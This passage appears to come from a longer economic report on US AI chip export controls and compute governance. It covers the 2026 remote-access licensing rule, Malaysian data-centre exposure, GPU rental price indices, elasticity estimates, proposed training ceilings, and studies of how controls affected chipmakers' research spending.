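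Both rentals that Introl describes would have needed a licence. The estimates below assume that the chips were B200s, a common Blackwell model with about 36,000 TPP.

| Rental | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 760 H100s or 330 B200s | 12 million | 1 |
| INF Tech, in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 Blackwell | 540 million | 45 |

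Japan isn't one of the five countries, but the limit on Chinese customers applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States.

A limit set in TPP has an advantage over a limit on the number of chips, because it doesn't allow more computing power as chips get faster. But as with the training-compute thresholds, smaller customers will reach it as computing power gets cheaper.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers combined. Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate limit on what a data centre provides to Chinese companies, while Wiley describes a limit on what it provides to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, the operator would exceed the limit and need a licence under Morrison Foerster's description, but would be far below the limit under Wiley's. The difference hardly matters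 for a data centre built for ByteDance, but it could determine whether a general-purpose neocloud accepts small Chinese customers.

The limit also covers "linked" data centres, which share work and copy data between them as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. That would reduce the risk of the sites being counted together, but the companies would lose some of the efficiency of running one large network. A Chinese developer could, in principle, rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It couldn't easily combine them for one training run, but it could use them to answer queries with finished models.

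### Washington's reasons

BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. If the government considers a chip too dangerous to sell to a company, letting the company rent the same chip in another country makes the ban much less effective. BIS (2026) therefore presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments.

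The licences for the five countries are a response to smuggling more than to renting. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 4 December 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Part of the evidence is that China records importing 75 times more Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping there. Some of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its next destination. Not every server contains AI chips, but the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, much more than an ordinary server costs.

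This evidence also affects which losses count as economic side-effects of the rule. If a cancelled shipment to Malaysia would have ended up in China illegally, the lost sale is an intended effect. The same is broadly true when the rule blocks a large training cluster for a Chinese developer. The side-effects are the harms to everyone else, such as a Malaysian hospital that waits longer for computing power or a local cloud company that can't get a loan.

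The way the government wrote the rule has added to the uncertainty. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies must now ask BIS to interpret a text that other people drafted. Morrison Foerster also objects to what it calls "contestable assertions" in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. If those rentals were illegal, operators could face penalties for business they believed was allowed, and a cautious bank would consider that risk.

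### The first reactions

The first published reports describe halted shipments and loans. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, two of the largest server makers, reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

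Banks put loans for related projects on hold, according to the same article. In one reported case, lenders withheld about $500 million in credit from a project that the cloud company Aolani was preparing for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Shares in Malaysian companies that build or run data centres also fell.

On 5 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported the largest figure, SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The count combines delays with cancellations and comes from one firm, which sells its data to investors and the industry. At $3 an hour each, that amount would rent about 480,000 H100s for one year or 96,000 for five years.

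The actual loss depends on which deals are delayed and which are cancelled. If all $12.58 billion arrived six months late and the companies' cost of capital were 10% a year, the delay would cost them about $0.6 billion. If every deal were cancelled and the providers had expected a 15% profit margin, they would lose $1.9 billion in profit, or more if they had already paid for buildings they couldn't fill. They would lose much less if they found other tenants at similar prices. So even if the count is accurate, the economic loss is probably well below $12.58 billion.

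The same SemiAnalysis article contains another figure of at least $11 billion for 2026. That figure is based on public trade statistics and seems to describe servers that reached China, so it isn't a second estimate of the damage.

### How much does Malaysia have at stake?

According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) of investment in 86 data centre and cloud computing projects in the first nine months of 2026. This was 35.2% of all the investment it approved in that period. The credit reportedly withheld from Aolani's project is less than 2% of the RM123.5 billion. SemiAnalysis's count is about 40% of it, but that count covers cloud business in general and isn't limited to Malaysia, while the Malaysian figure covers planned spending on buildings and equipment. An approved project may also never go ahead.

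Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that capital hadn't left the market but had become "more selective". Projects that depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might not be built.

That prediction needs some caution, because the same man said operators had ordered more electricity than they were sure to need. They wanted to lock in the price, and expected the profit from future demand to outweigh any penalty for unused power. In some cases they had reserved half of the electricity for Chinese clients. Some of this capacity might never have been built even without the rule.

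Exposure also varies widely between data centres. Industry sources told Mustaffa that centres with existing customers and a wider range of services were better placed. Malaysia also hosts ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping. The most vulnerable project is probably one that a small operator has financed with debt for a single Chinese tenant, because the operator still has to repay the loan if the tenant leaves.

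### Does the exclusion favour American cloud companies?

The exclusion for US-headquartered companies gives them an advantage in the five countries. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud and an American one each order 1,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks. The American company's supplier can ship the chips after filing a report, but the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence. If the application takes three months, the Malaysian company loses about $6.5 million in rent, at $3 an hour per chip. The legal work would cost far less, since 200 hours at the $157 an hour that BIS assumed in its customer-check proposal comes to $31,400.

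The delay therefore costs much more than the paperwork. The neocloud may also lose customers, since a bank that needs computing power in January has little reason to wait until April. The neocloud could promise a discount, but its lenders would probably want to see the licence before paying for the chips.

The advantage depends on a company's nationality, so a small American neocloud qualifies for the exclusion while a large Singaporean telecommunications company doesn't. The hyperscalers are likely to gain the most because they already have data centres and customers in the region. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion across all industries, compared with around RM38 billion each from China and Singapore.

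American companies can't simply take over the region's Chinese customers, though. The exclusion covers the licence for the five countries, but not the licence for renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. Microsoft would need BIS's permission to rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, just as a Malaysian provider would. American companies are therefore most likely to gain business from the rest of the market, including local firms, governments and customers from other countries.

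Some Chinese demand could move to the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Such a move would be an odd result for a rule against remote access, although American authorities can monitor a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Johor. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training in China but keep running finished models overseas, which would leave foreign providers some business.

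American companies may also have an advantage in buying unwanted chips. The licence requirement for the five countries covers transfers within a country as well as imports. A Malaysian operator that loses its Chinese tenant would generally need a licence to sell its H100s to another Malaysian company, but the exclusion should apply if it sells them to an American cloud company in Malaysia. A seller trying to meet the February deadline would find the American buyer much more convenient and might accept a lower price from it.

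There is good reason to expect some business to move from regional neoclouds to American companies, but no one has measured this yet. The early reports describe regional companies losing shipments and loans, but don't show that their customers have gone to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. BIS could reduce American companies' advantage by granting licences quickly to regional companies with no Chinese customers. It doesn't normally publish decisions on individual licences, so the first evidence of how it treats these companies will probably come from them.

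### Why a few weeks are not enough

The early reactions can't be attributed to the rule alone. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, then the former chief executive of Nvidia. Companies had good reason to be careful about shipments to Southeast Asia even before reading the rule. On 24 November, the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, along with six related companies. Malaysia then told its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. A supplier that stopped a shipment that week could have been reacting to any of these events.

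Money for data centres had also been getting scarcer for months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September 2026, down from $113 billion in June. In one week of October, shares of three neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15% to 20%, according to Parekh's *AI: Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (2026). A rule published in November cannot have caused these declines, and a bank that refused a Malaysian project late that month might have refused it without the rule.

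Most of the rule's deadlines are also still ahead. Shipments already in transit when it took effect can arrive until 21 December 2026 if they meet its conditions. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and may then change the limit or the way it counts linked data centres. Existing providers have until 17 February to obtain their licences. Suppliers have good reason to stop shipping until they understand the rule and resume once their lawyers are satisfied, so the first weeks could easily look worse than the first year as a whole.

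Congress may make the controls more permanent. The Remote Access Security Act, which would treat some kinds of remote access to controlled technology as exports, has passed the House of Representatives and gone to the Senate, according to Introl. An administration can withdraw a rule on its own, as this one did with the quotas, but it needs Congress to repeal a law. That permanence could matter more than the exact limit to an investor deciding whether to build a data centre that will take ten years to pay for itself.

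To estimate the lasting effect, researchers could compare the five countries with similar ones that don't need the licence, such as the Philippines and India, over a year or more. The most useful figures would be how much AI computing power comes into service, what share of it American companies own, and how long other buyers wait for chips. Tighter credit would be the more likely cause if construction slowed everywhere, and the licences would be if it slowed mainly in the five countries and mainly for companies from outside the United States.

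## Do restrictions make computing power dearer, and for whom?

Computing power becomes cheaper for the remaining customers when a rule bars others from buying it, and more expensive for everyone when a rule limits the total supply. US export rules mostly bar customers, so they have probably lowered chip rents in America, if they have affected them at all. Rents still rose steeply for most of 2026 because demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips.

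### How a rule moves the price

How much restrictions raise the price of computing power depends on the elasticities of demand and supply. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer. If demand elasticity is 1, buyers' total spending stays the same whatever the price.

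Suppose H100s rent for $3 an hour, their number is fixed, and a rule shuts out customers who account for 5% of demand. If the remaining customers spend the same total whatever the rent (a demand elasticity of 1), spending on the same number of chips falls by 5%, and so does the rent. If supply elasticity is also 1, owners withdraw some chips as the rent falls, and the drop is only about 2.5%. As a rule of thumb, the percentage change in price equals the percentage change in demand divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities. A rule that removes 5% of the chips would instead raise the rent by about as much.

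| The rule removes | Rent if supply can't respond | Rent if supply elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of demand | $2.85 (down 5%) | $2.92 (down 2.5%) |
| 5% of supply | $3.16 (up 5.3%) | $3.08 (up 2.6%) |

The middle column better fits the first months after a rule, and the right-hand column better fits the following years. Both columns could understate the effect. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* argued in spring 2026 that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, customers will accept much higher rents before they cut back. If the elasticity of demand were 0.5 and supply were fixed, losing 5% of demand would lower the rent by almost 10%.

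Most of the change is a transfer between chip owners and their customers. If a market has 100 chips and the hourly rent per chip falls from $3 to $2.85, the owners lose $15 an hour. Of that, $14.25 goes to the remaining customers, who pay less for the 95 chips they were already renting. The excluded customers' loss is separate and depends on what they would have earned with the chips.

The calculation also leaves out differences between regional markets. The November 2026 rule on remote access should push chips from Southeast Asia towards the United States and lower the price of renting them there. A Malaysian company with no Chinese connections could meanwhile pay more, because its local suppliers now need licences.

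### Chip rents in 2025 and 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and also arranges some deals. Half of the providers it asked were sold out of H100s and H200s (a version with more memory), even for a customer who wanted only 64.

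List prices kept rising into the autumn. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius's hourly price for an H100 rose from $2.95 in May to $4.50 on 1 October. Its price for a B300, a newer Blackwell model, rose from $6.10 to $9.50.

Price indices give a broader picture, though their price levels differ. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, bases its index on actual rentals. The South Korean article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's prices for August and September, and the Chinese article *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026) gives a later one. Silicon Data, a competing index firm, shows its own prices beside its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another set without naming the index.

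| Date in 2026 | Index | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ornn | $2.69 | – | – | – |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
| 21 November | Silicon Data | $3.10 | – | $6.94 | $7.59 |
| 28 November | Not named | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |
| Early December | Ornn | – | – | $8.92 | – |

The B200 price of 28 November is 37% above Silicon Data's price of a week earlier, yet the unnamed index rose only 4.7% that week, so the two sources must be measuring different things. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a similar gap between an index of actual deals, at $2.74 an hour, and the median of 36 advertised prices, at $3.53. Comparing prices over time is therefore safe only within one index. On Ornn's index, the B200 price rose 40% in the three months to early December, from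 $6.38 to $8.92.

Advertised prices rose less for older chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which follows 75 providers, puts the median for the newest chips at $2.12 in October 2024 and $5.45 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the H100 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for still older chips. These figures are rough because the mix of providers and models changed, but a small developer whose work runs on old hardware seems to have escaped most of the increase.

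The first reports of falling rents came in late November. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to a summary of that report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% within weeks. The head of one start-up, Featherless AI, had just signed three- to five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average.

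Prices for short rentals fell less. Ornn's B200 price dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Parekh puts the H200's price 16% below its early-November peak and the B300's 24% below its mid-October peak. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

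The rent on a five-year contract depends on what people expect a chip to earn in 2029 or 2030, while the hourly rent depends on how busy the chips are today. Rents on long contracts fell more, which suggests that buyers and sellers were mainly worried about a future surplus.

### What caused the rise and the fall?

Growing demand for AI services best explains the rise. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to over $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Supply was also limited. Memory prices rose four- to fivefold in a year and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Compute governance caused neither the growth in demand nor these supply problems.

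The evidence on demand was mixed later in the year. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that chip rents rose during 2026 while prices fell for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, which developers sell by the million. Parekh's figures show B200 rents up 48% since late August and Anthropic's token prices down 49%. A company whose rents and prices both changed that much would need to get 2.9 times as many tokens out of each chip-hour to cover its rent as well as before. Better software can provide some of that increase, but rents seem unlikely to keep rising indefinitely while tokens get cheaper.

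Silicon Data's token index fell from $0.79 per million tokens on 14 November to $0.65 a week later. The index also falls when users switch to cheaper models, so the drop doesn't prove that demand weakened.

Expensive credit can raise or lower chip rents. It can raise them because cloud companies build less, which makes existing chips scarcer. Some analysts used this to explain a rise of nearly 60% in H100 rents over the year, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) in 星島日報, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. But AI companies also borrow to pay rent, and 财联社 lists higher financing costs among the reasons their demand weakened.

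Credit has become more expensive for some providers. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that most of CoreWeave's debt carries 7% interest because customers with top credit ratings back it, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. On $1 billion of debt, eight extra percentage points cost $80 million a year.

Surplus capacity was the newest influence on prices. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups had rented too much capacity, and its article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes them subletting. JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. In late August, however,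 Nvidia indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of demand the next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*).

The export rule is a less likely cause of the first declines, because B300 rental prices had peaked a month before it took effect. It could explain part of the later declines. 财联社 names it as one cause of a short-term chip surplus in the US, and SemiAnalysis expected it to divert chips from Asia to the US.

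A rough calculation suggests that the rule had a small effect on rents. The cloud business that SemiAnalysis counted as delayed or cancelled would use about 480,000 H100s for a year, or 3% of the chips in JPMorgan's forecast for 2026. If supply is fixed and demand elasticity is 1, losing 3% of demand would lower rents by about 3%.

The effect on the open market could be larger, because AI developers have already reserved much of the supply under long contracts. If only a fifth of the 16.3 million chips were available to rent, another 480,000 would increase that pool by 15% and lower rents by about 13%, still far less than the reported 30% to 40%. 中财网 describes only a small one-off dip in hourly rents after the rule change and otherwise stable prices, which fits the lower estimate better.

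### Who feels a change in rents first?

Small developers are more exposed to the market price than large ones because their contracts are shorter. In SemiAnalysis's breakdown of the market, large AI developers mostly sign for four or five years, so they can borrow or plan against a known price. Smaller ones usually sign for one to three years, and the least committed customers rent by the hour.

Long contracts are also much cheaper. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares cloud companies' annual revenue per megawatt of AI hardware. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million. Three-year contracts at another provider, IREN, bring in just over half of that, and a group of five-year contracts brings in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Part of the gap may come from when the contracts were signed, since one signed before the shortage would be cheap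 whatever its length.

When a rule changes rents, start-ups are therefore the first to gain or lose. A start-up that rents 64 Blackwell chips all year saves $2.2 million if the price falls from $15 to $11 an hour per chip. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying SpaceX about $11.

The saving may not last. Lower rents reduce the income of neoclouds that have to repay expensive debt, so they build less, and rents rise again. A price fall in the first weeks after an export rule is therefore a poor predictor of prices two years later.

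### Selling to China without delaying Americans

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its restrictions on exporting chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips, whereas the Bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse them. More customers competing for the same chips would normally raise the price for Americans, so the Bureau attached conditions to protect them.

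The main condition is that the total processing performance of a chip model sent to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Americans have received a million H200s, China can receive 500,000, or a third of the combined total. Shipments count from when the model first went on sale in America, so an established chip starts with a large allowance. A chip designed only for China has no allowance, because none have been shipped to American customers.

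The seller must also certify that the exports won't delay any American order for advanced chips beyond normal lead times or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and a total of 28.3 hours of extra paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate is unlikely to include the time needed to gather evidence about the world's foundry capacity.

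These conditions protect Americans from delays but not from higher prices. Nvidia could charge Americans more because Chinese customers are also bidding, and still deliver every order on time. The protection is strongest during a severe shortage, when Americans need it most, because a seller can't easily certify that no American will wait longer, so the rule comes close to a ban. Sellers can easily certify this when they have unsold servers, but Americans don't need the protection then.

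The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have gone further. It would have required sellers to offer advanced chips to American buyers, and certify that they had no backlog of American orders, before exporting the chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Senate included the idea in its annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version that December. Nvidia objected that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else. If so, the requirement would have added paperwork without giving American buyers better access to chips.

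If American buyers do face a queue, the largest ones would probably gain most from a right to buy first, because they can pay for thousands of servers and have buildings with enough electricity to run them. Most start-ups rent computing power, so they would benefit only if the extra chips went to companies that rent them out. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill, which suggests they expected to gain from it.

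Start-ups could still benefit indirectly, because hyperscalers rent out some of what they buy and neoclouds would have the same right to buy first. But SemiAnalysis found that some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers during the shortage, and that smaller AI companies were agreeing to pay more than 20% in advance. Priority over foreign buyers wouldn't help start-ups with either problem.

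### Limits on building data centres

Rules that slow construction raise rents for everyone by restricting supply, though few set an outright cap. For example, the federal bills described in Compute Forecast's *Virginia Rep. Subramanyam Unveils National Data Center Legislation Package* cover data centres' location, power costs, water use and security. But Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and many companies built across the strait in Malaysia instead.

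Cape Fear Advisors' figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of delay. On five-year contracts, a gigawatt of hardware earns between $9.7 billion and $18.7 billion a year. Building it costs about $10 billion a year, spread over five years. A company that postpones the whole project by a year therefore loses between nothing and $9 billion, before electricity and wages. If it has already bought the chips, it loses nearly all the revenue, because the chips age even in storage.

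A shortage of data-centre space can make chips cheaper but computing power more expensive. 中财网 reports concern that more chips will be produced than data centres have room to install. Nvidia would then have to discount its chips, while companies with finished, powered data centres could raise their rents. Hyperscalers and established neoclouds would gain at the expense of new providers and customers without long contracts.

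Supporters of these limits on data centres want to protect nearby residents' electricity bills and water supply. If a data centre raises other people's bills, its rents don't cover its full cost, and a rule that makes the owner pay would raise those rents for a good reason. This argument is stronger for charges on power and water than for a blanket ban, which also stops data centres that do no such harm.

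### Ceilings on training and on clusters

A ceiling on training removes demand, so it should make computing power cheaper for other uses. If training models for release takes 40% of AI compute, as Kumar and Manning assume, a ceiling that eliminated three-quarters of that training would cut total demand by 30%. Rental prices would fall by 30% if supply were fixed and demand elasticity were 1, or by 16% if supply elasticity were also 1. Chip owners and their lenders would bear most of the loss, and companies that only run finished models would save money. Chip makers would then produce less, so part of the saving would disappear over time.

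The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the precursor provision would criminalise today's AI. The cost depends greatly on whether that is right. A ban on future models alone would leave developers with products to sell and chips to run them on, but one that included current models would also remove the revenue that pays for the chips. The 30% in the calculation above would then be far too low.

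*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s or the equivalent. The training limit is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. At $3 an hour per chip, a run at that limit costs about $2.1 million, and a 16-chip cluster costs about $420,000 a year.

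Leading developers would lose the most money under such a treaty, because they could no longer train the models that justify their spending. But unlike the American thresholds, the treaty would also affect start-ups and university groups. A company with $5 million for computing could not spend it all on one training run, and a company with 17 H100s would need to have them monitored even if it used them only to predict the weather.

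Scher and colleagues answer that existing AI applications would remain available, and that the restrictions are worth their cost because superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Lower profits for chip owners are a weak objection for someone who takes that danger seriously, while someone who considers it remote would see a large loss with little in return. The economic estimates can narrow the disagreement about what a ceiling costs, but most of the disagreement is about how large the danger is.

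## Have chip controls slowed innovation or redirected it?

Export controls have reduced American suppliers' sales in China, and some studies find that the affected companies also produce fewer patents. Nvidia, which had the most to lose, still spent 64% more on research in mid-2026 than a year earlier. In China, the controls have made advanced chips scarce, but they also seem to have pushed companies to develop their own technology.

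### From lost sales to lost research

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so a rule that cuts sales could slow the development of the next generation of chips. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates how much research spending would fall if American chip companies lost some or all of their sales to China. ITIF is a Washington think tank that wants to keep the controls to a minimum. The companies sold about $77 billion of chips to China in 2024 and spent 17.7% of their total revenue on research. If they lost all their Chinese sales and kept spending the same share of revenue, they would spend about $14 billion less on research, a cut of a quarter.

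| Share of Chinese sales lost | Revenue lost | Research lost | Revenue gained by Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $76.7 billion | $14 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 10% | $7.7 billion | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |

ITIF describes the top row as a hypothetical case in which trade in every kind of chip stops, including memory, sensors and the cheap chips in cars. People sometimes quote it as the cost of the controls, but the rules mainly restrict advanced chips and the machines that make them.

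The model also assumes that American companies can't sell the affected chips to anyone else, and that competitors take over the lost sales in proportion to their current market shares. The second assumption probably understates what Chinese companies gain in AI chips, because US rules also cover many foreign chips made with American technology. Korean or Taiwanese competitors therefore often can't take over the lost sales.

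In 2020, Boston Consulting Group predicted that the restrictions then in force would reduce American chip companies' share of the world market by 8 percentage points within three to five years, and that a complete ban on sales to China would reduce it by 18 points. The forecast started from 2018 figures, when their share was about 48%. The US government then tightened the restrictions several times, but by 2024 the American share was 50.4%, according to ITIF's own data. The predicted decline didn't happen, although the share might have been even higher without the controls.

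### What happened to American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures past losses at American companies whose Chinese customers were put on US government blacklists. The strictest of these is the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on it, and the government usually refuses.

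The researchers collected the names of 732 blacklisted Chinese companies, universities and institutes by hand and matched them with a database that records who supplies whom. They found 92 blacklisted companies with a total of 358 American suppliers, and 176 of those suppliers were doing business with them around the time of the listing. Most of the affected suppliers make electronics or industrial machinery.

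Each affected supplier was compared with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China, but not to anyone on the lists, from three years before the listing to three years after. Tariffs and other general problems in trade with China should have hurt both groups, so a difference that appears after the listing is more likely to come from the controls.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change |
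|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days of the announcement | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Number of employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital investment | No significant change |
| Chinese customers dropped, not counting blacklisted ones | Up 50% to 75% |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60% to 68% |
| American customers | No significant change |

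The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in that part of the study. Banks also gave affected companies fewer term loans, charged them higher interest and required faster repayment, according to confidential loan records for 331 companies, 71 of them affected. Credit lines didn't change.

The losses were so large partly because suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, and didn't make up for this by finding new customers at home or in allied countries during the next three years. They may have dropped the unlisted customers because an American exporter can be liable if its customer passes the goods on to a blacklisted company.

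The $130 billion is the total change in the companies' market value across listings from 2010 to 2022. It isn't an annual loss of sales, and most of it is unrelated to AI chips. The main estimates also exclude 17 cases in which the supplier's share price fell more after a later listing than after the first. Crosignani and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they included those cases.

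Companies cut staff but not investment in buildings and equipment, which suggests that they still expected to grow in the long run. They may not have cut research spending either, but the study didn't measure it.

### Did research budgets shrink?

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Companies that said the October 2022 controls had affected them spent 68% more on research in the two years after the controls than in the two years before, while the other companies spent 27% more. After the US blacklisted Huawei in 2019, research spending rose by about 30% in both groups, and patent filings rose by 21% in the affected group and 12% in the other.

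The CSIS study shows that research kept growing after the controls, but not how fast it would have grown without them, so it does not show that the controls encouraged research. The 2022 rules targeted chips for AI data centres, so the affected companies were the ones that benefited most when demand for AI took off a few weeks later. CSIS gives this as a possible explanation for the growth, along with government subsidies, the companies' large market shares and their continued access to the best customers and suppliers.

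Studies with a closer comparison group are less reassuring. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, Peking University, 2025) followed 160 American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies and found that their innovation, measured by patents, declined. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found a negative effect on American suppliers' innovation. The Peking University study puts the initial fall in share prices at 2.9%, close to the 2.5% in the New York study, but the two studies use the same commercial database to identify American suppliers, so they aren't fully independent.

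In an undergraduate thesis, *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Compton (2026) found that the October 2022 rules had no significant effect on research spending or on a measure that includes patents. The rules may have had no effect, or the effect may have been too small to detect among a limited number of companies.

Controls can also hurt sales they don't cover. The US Census Bureau's working paper *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) examined the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American companies exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries, and had a lower average payroll. The share of American exports under some form of control doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face this kind of cost.

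The studies suggest that companies that lose important Chinese customers and can't replace them probably do somewhat less research. AI chipmakers have mostly been able to replace theirs.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China were "essentially nil" in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Its total revenue that quarter was still a record $57.0 billion. A year later, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. That is one and a half times what ITIF thought the whole American chip industry could lose in a year.

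The accounts that Nvidia (2026) published in August show what happened to research.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $4.29 billion | 9.2% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.05 billion | 7.3% |

Nvidia's research spending rose by 64% while its revenue doubled, so the share of revenue it spends on research fell. This is a problem for any forecast that estimates lost research spending by multiplying lost sales by a fixed percentage. Nvidia also returned $26 billion to its shareholders in the second of these quarters, 3.7 times what it spent on research, so it isn't short of money for engineers. If it had earned a few billion dollars more in China, most of the extra profit would probably have gone to shareholders.

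A company that sells everything it makes may lose little from export controls. Suppose Nvidia can produce 100 chips and has orders for 120, including 15 from China. If a rule cancels the Chinese orders, 105 remain, and Nvidia still sells all 100 chips. If it had started with only 105 orders, 90 would remain, and ten chips would go unsold.

The second case could become more relevant. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), while the company assumes no data-centre chip sales to China in its forecast for the next quarter. If the reports of unsold servers in late November are the start of a surplus, the loss of Chinese customers will hurt Nvidia more than it did during the shortage.

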